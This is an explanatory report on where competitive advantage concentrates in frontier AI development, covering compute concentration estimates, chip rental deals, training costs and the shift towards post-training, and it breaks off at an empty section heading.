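# Where competitive advantage concentrates in frontier AI development: compute, evaluation, post-training or deployment

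## What are the stages of building a frontier model, and what would make one of them decisive?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, program, answer questions and operate other software. Building one takes specialised chips, data, electricity and experienced researchers, and only a handful of companies do it at the highest level. People disagree about what keeps others out. The obstacle may be getting enough computing power for the first round of training, doing the later training that makes a model useful, measuring what the model can do, or serving it to millions of customers. The answer matters for competition policy and for any company or country that hopes to catch up.

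### One model's life

Well before the training run that produces a model, researchers train many smaller models to learn which design, data mix and settings deserve a larger run. They throw most of these models away. The experiments require computing power ("compute") and the judgement of people who have done such work before. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, notes that many cost estimates count only the compute used in the final training run.

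The final run begins with pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words, and after each round the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that later predictions improve. The main input is compute, supplied by thousands of chips working together, and the second is data. Performance rises predictably with compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

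Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. The developer shows it examples of good answers, pays people to rate its output, and has it practise in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or task sets with an automatic grader. Training then shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The main inputs are good tasks and reliable graders. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that this phase typically needs far less compute than training from scratch. That claim is about adapting models in general and may not hold for RL at the frontier.

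Developers measure a model's capability and safety throughout development, and with more urgency before release. Tasks the model has never seen are scarce, and evaluation depends on them because a model that saw the questions in training can score well without being able to do the work. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October, it placed 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers. Experts have to write such tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data suppliers for GDPx, a benchmark of eleven high-value fields from chip design to law.

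Release is mostly a decision about access. Corrigan distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's service, and places gated models in between. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two of these ways. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it sold Claude Fable 5.2 to any customer and offered Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations that pass a verification programme.

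The next stage is serving the model to customers. Running the model to produce an answer, called inference, uses compute, so this stage again requires chips, along with enough customers to keep them busy. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens. It also sells the model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all train models of their own.

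Later stages of building a frontier model feed back into earlier ones. Conversations with users can become training data, and revenue pays for the next round of experiments. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the industry as a network with loops. The paper builds its map from public documents in English, starting with 36 model providers, so the map is densest around the large developers and leaves out private deals.

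### The frontier developers in late 2026

The three companies clearly at the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, up from 57 for a predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

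Other measures rank the companies differently. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the last week of November, with its third model tied on points with Meta's Muse Wonder, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering. Because a different company leads on each measure, the ranking among the three doesn't mean much.

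How far the rest trail also depends on the measure. The best Chinese model on Arena's general list, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd, with 1488 points against the leader's 1527. By the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100, a modest difference. The gap is wider on the Intelligence Index. In October the strongest open-weight entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights had not yet been released), scored 46 against 58 for the best closed model. That 12-point gap was 3 points before the index changed, so part of the widening may come from the new tests.

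### Expensive, concentrated, lasting

Evidence that a stage of AI development is expensive is weak evidence that a few companies control most of it, and evidence that they control it now is weak evidence that they will continue to. Writers on this subject often conflate these three claims.

High cost alone keeps out only companies that cannot raise the money. Vipra and Korinek cited a press estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost over $100 million, but judged that costs were not high enough to deter entry for long at that level of performance. They expected the real barrier to appear for larger models. Other companies did enter. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of later work by the same two researchers, counted at least 14 companies in what it called an incredibly dynamic market for frontier models in October 2024.

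Concentration describes how unevenly companies hold something at one moment, and economists have two standard measures of it. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few firms, so that CR3 is the combined share of the top three. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares. It runs from near zero, for a crowd of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, which the concentration ratio does not do. Take two invented markets with four developers each:

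| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 30% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 30% | 10% |
| Fourth | 10% | 10% |
| CR3 | 90% | 90% |
| HHI | 2,800 | 5,200 |

The concentration ratio is the same for Markets A and B, but their HHIs differ. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.6 for Market A and 1.9 for Market B.

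Real figures are rarely this complete, so public data often allow only a range for the HHI. For cloud computing in February 2024, Corrigan cites shares of 31% for Amazon, 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google, but gives no breakdown of the remaining 34%. The squares of the three known shares add up to 1,658. The HHI is therefore between about 1,658, if very many small providers hold the rest, and 2,022, if the other providers are as large as they can be without overtaking Google.

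The result also depends on how market share is measured. Vipra and Korinek measured the 2023 chatbot market once by website visits and once by company valuations. Both measures treat companies as independent of one another, although Cen and colleagues record Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google's parent company has also funded Anthropic.

Neither number measures how long a lead lasts. A market that one firm leads for ten years can have the same HHI as one where the lead changes every quarter. *AI and the Economy* (2026) observes that market dominance "is rarely permanent", which is fair as history but doesn't indicate how long a particular lead will last. In AI, recent leads have lasted weeks. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Intelligence Index and Google's best model scored 50. Two weeks later, Google released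 Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 60. So a stage could be costly and concentrated in three companies, yet none of them could count on it for a lasting lead.

### Four tests for a decisive stage

Four questions, put to each stage in turn, do more to settle the matter than its price.

*Is the input scarce?* An input is scarce if its supply cannot grow quickly even when buyers offer more money. Vipra and Korinek argue that skilled researchers are scarce in the short term because their expertise takes years to acquire. They add that a newcomer must often hire from the market leaders, whose staff usually won't move to a weaker company without a large pay rise. Advanced chips are also scarce, because few firms can design and manufacture them. Electricity may be a very large expense without being scarce.

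*Can a poorer developer rent or buy it?* Cloud providers rent out chips by the hour, so a small developer doesn't have to pay for its own data centre. But money is not always enough. At the end of 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, provided that Nvidia got permission to sell its H200 chips in China. Renting from a competitor also makes a developer dependent on it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models the conditions under which a company that controls an essential input profits from giving rivals in a neighbouring market worse terms of access. The paper assumes a single dominant supplier, but three major suppliers were selling model access to businesses in April 2026, so it probably overstates the danger where customers can switch.

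*Can others copy it?* The evidence is mixed. In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", partly because small models could approach the large ones by training on their outputs, a technique called distillation. Its example was Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained on answers from ChatGPT. Vipra and Korinek countered with later research finding that such imitations matched the larger models on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. Published ideas are easier to copy. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a commercial success on it. Developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

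*Does holding it today help a company to hold it tomorrow?* This is the hardest test to apply because it concerns a mechanism rather than a quantity. It requires finding a loop, such as customers whose use improves the model, which then attracts more customers, and judging how strong it is. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek judged the loop through user data to be real but minor compared with the effects of scale. They also drew on earlier management research, according to which the strength of a first-mover advantage depends on how fast the technology and the market change. They concluded that an AI developer could keep an early lead only through continued heavy spending on products, marketing and distribution.

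For a stage to be decisive, its input has to meet all three conditions. It must be scarce, impossible for rivals to rent or copy, and self-renewing for whoever has it. Scarce chips that anyone can rent at the market price raise everyone's costs but don't exclude any particular competitor. A secret training method that rivals work out after six months gives a six-month lead. Know-how is a plausible candidate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, argues that money alone does not buy the accumulated experience of the leading laboratories. However, employees take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

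### Why high fixed costs point to few producers

The best-known economic case for expecting few frontier developers, made by Vipra and Korinek, starts from the structure of costs and does not single out a stage. Training a model is a fixed cost, the same however many people use the model. Answering a query is a variable cost, which they take to be low. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one unit of output and q the number of units sold, the average cost per unit is F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

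Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to build and $1 per million tokens to serve. A developer that sells a billion units of a million tokens each has an average cost of $2 per unit. A newcomer with the same build and serving costs but a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11. Because of these economies of scale, the newcomer has to charge more for the same quality or lose money until it catches up.

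Economies of scope add to them, because one model can, with minor changes, both plan holidays and check computer code. Three specialised models at $1 billion each would cost $3 billion, while one general model plus $50 million of adaptation for each of three uses would cost $1.15 billion. Vipra and Korinek argue that a single producer would cost society least, since every additional one repeats the same training, and that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly. In practice they expected one or a few firms to dominate the frontier, with intense competition among less advanced models, for which computing power and suitably skilled engineers are easier to find.

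The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on assumptions that one can question separately. One assumption, which Vipra and Korinek state openly, is that these models' output is economically useful and will become more so. Few would now dispute this.

The assumption that serving costs are low is less secure. If serving a unit costs $10 instead of $1, the leader's average cost is $11 and the newcomer's is $20. The gap is still $9, but the newcomer now pays less than twice what the leader pays, instead of more than five times as much. Corrigan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent some $700,000 a day running ChatGPT in its early months, and such costs grow as a product gains users. Corrigan also notes that newer techniques, which use more compute while a model works on an answer, keep the industry dependent on computing power.

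Frontier developers pay the fixed cost again with every generation, and the sum grows, whereas the argument also assumes that a company pays it once and spreads it over a long period of sales. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Repeated payment favours companies with large revenue, but it also reopens the contest with each generation, so a rival that skipped one can enter at the next.

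Another premise is that one model serves every use about equally well. If that is false, several producers could coexist, each the best at something. The November releases offer some support for this. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in three-dimensional design and robotics and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in physics reasoning, while Gemini 4 Carbon came first on an office-automation benchmark in Anthropic's own tests. The margins are small, however, and a general model that is second-best at everything may still be the cheaper purchase.

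Three years on, the prediction has held up in part. The frontier has few producers, but three of them are closely matched and cut their prices as they compete, which does not fit a natural monopoly. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the journal version of the paper, shifts the emphasis, describing "fierce competition among the leading players" and saying that economies of scale and scope "may" create a tendency towards greater concentration. That tendency may be real but hidden so far by investors' willingness to fund losses.

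The assumption that matters most for locating the advantage is the last one, that every competitor must pay all of F, the combined cost of chips, data and salaries. A developer that starts from somebody else's open-weight model skips pre-training and pays much less, but it begins with only that model's capabilities.

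## How evenly is computing power spread among the leading developers?

Compute is the part of a frontier model's fixed cost that outsiders can estimate best, because data centres, power contracts and chip sales leave public traces. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses such traces to estimate the chip fleets of five American developers. The estimates are for the end of December 2025 and cover every chip a developer uses, whether for research, training or serving customers.

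Adding up different kinds of chip requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit does not account for how many chips sit idle.

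| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
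| All five | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The intervals come from running each estimate many times with different plausible inputs and keeping the middle 90% of the results. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the larger fleet. SpaceXAI's interval ends well below where Anthropic's begins.

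### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

Developers rarely publish a count of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from data on electricity or money. OpenAI is the simplest case because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. This was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. The newer chips therefore provide some 75% more computing for the same power,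 which is why OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 while its power capacity roughly tripled.

Spending provides a check on the estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the price of renting an H100e gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000.

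Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. A competitor may have reasons to get that number wrong, so the interval is wide. The calculation uses a central value of 1,377 megawatts and assumes that 52% of the power ran Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, at 754 H100e per megawatt, while the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips at about 977. The average is 0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977, or about 861 H100e per megawatt, which multiplied by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

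Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate for Anthropic conflicts with reported spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025 as OpenAI did, and 42% of OpenAI's fleet would be about 730,000 H100e, below the estimated range for Anthropic. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip. The capacity of its data centres supports the higher estimate. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a second site in Mississippi, which probably serves it too, held another 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

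It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's computing power goes to their AI laboratories. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which some 69% were running, and has disclosed that around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total. Those two percentages are largely guesswork, according to the documentation. So is the assumption that Meta's AI laboratory gets about half of the company's running chips, with most of the others used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

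SpaceXAI is the best documented of the five because SpaceX is now a listed company and has disclosed much about its two Colossus campuses near Memphis, Tennessee. Even so, its documented computing power for December 2025 is 635,000 H100e, slightly above the announced 615,000.

No comparable estimates exist yet for late 2026, but partial evidence shows the fleets growing quickly. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, with roughly 1.1 million left for its own laboratory after it leased capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic gained some 280,000 from that lease and around 200,000 from the growth of the Indiana campus, which would bring it to about 1.67 million before counting any other contract. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent the year before. Anthropic's lead over Meta's laboratory is therefore probably wider than the December table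 suggests, though Meta's own rental deals were also due to start.

### An even five, and a long drop below them

Five firms of equal size would have an HHI of 2,000. These developers' HHI of 2,219 is equivalent to about 4.5 equal firms, so compute is spread fairly evenly within the group. Uncertainty in the estimates doesn't change this much. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both at the top of their intervals and the other three at the bottom, an unlikely combination, the HHI would be about 2,790, equivalent to 3.6 equal firms.

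The distribution of computing power among the leading developers hardly changed during 2025, although their total capacity grew more than fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 DeepMind had about 420,000 H100e, OpenAI 385,000, Meta 248,000, Anthropic 209,000 and SpaceXAI 203,000, which gives an HHI of about 2,190.

An HHI calculated for only five developers doesn't measure how far behind the others are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s (H100e) were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but the estimate assumes that a chip takes a quarter to reach a working data centre. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e is 38% of the operating stock. If installation takes two quarters, the stock falls to about 12 million and the share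 rises to 51%.

Most of the world's other chips are probably used to recommend videos, place advertisements, generate images or run smaller companies' models. Some belong to Microsoft and Amazon, whose own AI laboratories may be larger than outsiders know. Apart from those two, there is little sign that any other developer has a fleet near the size of SpaceXAI's, the smallest of the five. The American startup Reflection AI rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, which would rent about 46,000 H100e at the price Google pays SpaceX for similar capacity. SpaceXAI was using thirteen times as much in December 2025.

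Chinese developers disclose less, but the money they raise gives a sense of scale. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) both went public in 2026, and according to the mid-2026 essay *The Warring States Period*, Z.ai recently raised $4 billion from a stock sale. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If Z.ai spent all $4 billion on compute, it would last about 65 days at Anthropic's rate. DeepSeek, which raised over $7 billion, could match that rate for nearly four months. Funds raised are an imperfect measure, since companies also spend what they earn and have salaries to pay, but the gap is still far larger than any within the group of five.

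Computing power is also unevenly spread between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Those shares are based on where the machines are located, but a company can rent machines in another country.

### Using chips without owning them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips in the table. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. The laboratories at Google and Meta use their parent companies' chips, but have to compete for them with search, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers.

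Anthropic relies heavily on rented equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Forlini puts its total commitments between $542 billion and $567 billion, while MarketWatch's estimate is $807 billion because it adds potential spending to firm commitments. About $213.8 billion in commitments either depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or falls under contracts that one side can end, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

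A developer with enough money can rent a frontier-sized fleet instead of building one, even from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, and later deals raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Google then agreed to lease 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. SpaceXAI had built one of the industry's largest fleets in record time, and these deals gave part of that advantage to two developers with better models.

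Google's lease works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, found in August 2025. The general rise in prices, which Epoch AI put at about 30% by May, may explain part of the difference. The rest looks like a premium for getting a very large number of chips at once, and few customers can pay that.

Renting computing power also makes a developer vulnerable to its suppliers. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. All three have invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied but doesn't oblige them to offer it the best terms.

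The SpaceX contracts commit both sides for less time than their headline value suggests. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX could withdraw before the replacement capacity arrives. Musk, however, said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 GW, though neither company has announced an order.

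A developer that rents its chips also takes on a financial risk, because it must often pay whether or not it needs them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. If demand falls short, Google can move idle chips to its search engine or rent them to others. Anthropic has less room to do so because its business is its models.

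Anthropic has started to loosen these ties. It wrote software that distributes its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so that it doesn't depend on any single chip designer. Under a new programme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases capacity from them for five years at $125.2 billion. This removes competing cloud companies from part of the chain, but Anthropic still rents its capacity and has to get its chips from other companies.

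### Who controls chips, buildings and power

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's fleet quadrupled and Anthropic's grew faster still. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow their share by a third each year. They would double it in about two and a half years and hold roughly 80% within five. At that point they could grow only as fast as chip production, and smaller developers would have to outbid them for whatever was left.

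An analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), found that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic says it does not have enough compute to meet customer demand, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Nvidia designs the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute, and the main alternatives come from AMD, Google and Amazon. These designers depend on manufacturers with limited capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025. Packaging joins processors to stacks of this very fast memory in a single unit. A designer that could have obtained more processors would still have had to wait for packaging and memory.

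The companies that buy chips in bulk, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own most of the world's stock, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 GW of capacity, of which Amazon and Google are to supply 11 GW, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙, 2026), which draws on an analysis by The Information. OpenAI plans a larger total, 30 GW by 2030. Suppliers have yet to deliver this capacity, and some of it may never come into use.

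Developers also need data centers to house their chips, and the largest projects are running late. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) describes the two developers looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for gigawatt projects. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would fill between 63 and 95 sites of that size. A developer that can use many small sites gets capacity sooner, and it also starts bidding for sites that smaller competitors would want.

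Grid connections are scarcer than electricity itself. In some places a new data centre waits years for one, so developers have begun to install their own gas generators. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic paid around $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 GW of generators, more than its entire capacity at the end of 2025. The article also covers SpaceX's proposal for a $24 billion gas plant and computing site in Texas, which still needs approval. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation at data centres, enough to power 65% of American homes, though many of these plants may never be built. Developers that can afford generators can get power sooner, but they still face waiting lists at turbine makers.

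### Does more compute mean a better model?

The three companies at the top of the Intelligence Index in late November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also had the most compute eleven months earlier. If compute made no difference, the top three of the five companies would be the same on both measures one time in ten, so the match is suggestive but could be luck. The order within the group doesn't match, since Anthropic leads the index but had about a third less compute than OpenAI.

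Compute and capability also influence each other. A developer whose models sell well can rent more chips (revenue paid for much of Anthropic's growth in 2026), so its fleet may be large because its models were already good. The fleets at the end of 2024 are more informative because they predate that growth. SpaceXAI then had about as much compute as Anthropic, and Meta probably had slightly more than either, but SpaceXAI's and Meta's models still fell behind.

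Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024 and said it would use them to train frontier models. In 2025 it disclosed a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 chips and never released. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentary on the second quarter of 2026, attributes this to dysfunction and constant leadership changes, and expresses doubt that Meta will ever produce a leading general-purpose model.

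That judgement looks too harsh now. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, and offered researchers very high pay. By mid-2026 its Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive for its price, and in November its Muse Wonder had the same score as the third-placed model on Arena. Meta added chips, people and new management in the same months, so we can't tell which of them mattered to its recovery.

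SpaceXAI's case is a little clearer, because at first it had more compute than it could use well. It leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic when its Grok models were no longer competitive and senior staff were leaving. SpaceX then bought Cursor, which makes programming tools, and used data from Cursor to train Grok 4.5. *The Warring States Period* credits that model with bringing the company back into contention, though not to the frontier. The improvement came after SpaceX had leased out part of its compute, which suggests that a shortage of data and skilled people had held the company back more than a shortage of compute. Compute may still have helped, since even after the lease SpaceXAI had more chips than at the end of 2025.

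A late start is another possible explanation, at least for SpaceXAI, whose predecessor was founded only in 2023. It doesn't fit Google well, since Google's researchers invented much of the underlying technology and it had the largest fleet of any company. Second Thoughts called Google the most surprising failure of early 2026 and attributed this to the distractions of an established business. That verdict dated quickly, as Google was back within five points of the leader by November. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead mainly to its early concentration on business customers, a strategic explanation that doesn't depend on the size of its fleet.

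The estimates may also overstate how much compute the trailing laboratories had. If Meta's recommendation systems used more of its chips than Epoch AI assumes, its laboratory might have had about half of Anthropic's compute in December 2025, and lack of compute would explain part of its trouble. Developers with the same total can also divide it differently between experiments and customers. The idea that chips alone produce good models still fails, because SpaceXAI's fleet is well documented and the company had spare capacity.

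A large fleet does seem to help a developer survive mistakes. *The Warring States Period* points out that Meta and SpaceX have profitable businesses that can pay for repeated attempts at the frontier. Each failed, changed its staff or its data, and tried again at full scale within a year or so. A developer that had spent all its money on one large training run probably could not have tried again.

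## How much of the barrier is the pre-training run itself?

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, gives a rough idea of what one large training run costs. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking a middle value from each range (63,000 chips, 122 days, $2.12) gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

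OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied the 185 million chip-hours for a run of that size in under five days, if they could all have been used on one job. Even Reflection AI, with about 46,000 rented H100e, would need only about five and a half months. A well-funded newcomer can therefore afford the biggest run of early 2025.

The largest pre-training runs keep growing because scaling laws let developers predict, before spending the money, that a larger run will produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The cost of a run has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved. The difference between the two rates, a factor of about 1.4 a year, is consistent with a finding cited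 in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled roughly every two years.

A training run of any given size stops being exclusive quite soon. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend at the time continued, about 30 models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027, though one developer can account for several of them.

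### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each whole-number generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve models more per unit of compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers developed new ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because the starting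 amount was smaller.

In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model might need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

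OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry, since Anthropic's models had been better than its own at programming and many people had expected a "GPT-5" since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as its time, data and experiments allowed. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but it is unclear how much that affected the decision.

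The saving was probably temporary. By one estimate, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, spending on post-training would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, and the next tenfold increase would bring it above the cost of any run known at the time. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or RL environments prevented it.

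Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than its predecessor, despite its smaller final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected at the time to spend $9 billion in 2025.

### The models of 2026

Outsiders know much less about more recent runs. In mid-2026 the largest run in Epoch AI's records was still that of Grok 4, a model from the previous summer, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost around $500 million. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, contains a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. That would be 2.6 times Grok 4, about half of what a fivefold annual trend predicts. The guess is one author's inference, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

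At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion, and somewhat less on newer chips. Anthropic could afford that, having spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A $1.3 billion run would be about a fifth of that amount. Anthropic's total compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

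Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate training from experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their compute and that governments set up confidential channels for reporting it. The best evidence on that division is about two years old.

### Where research compute goes

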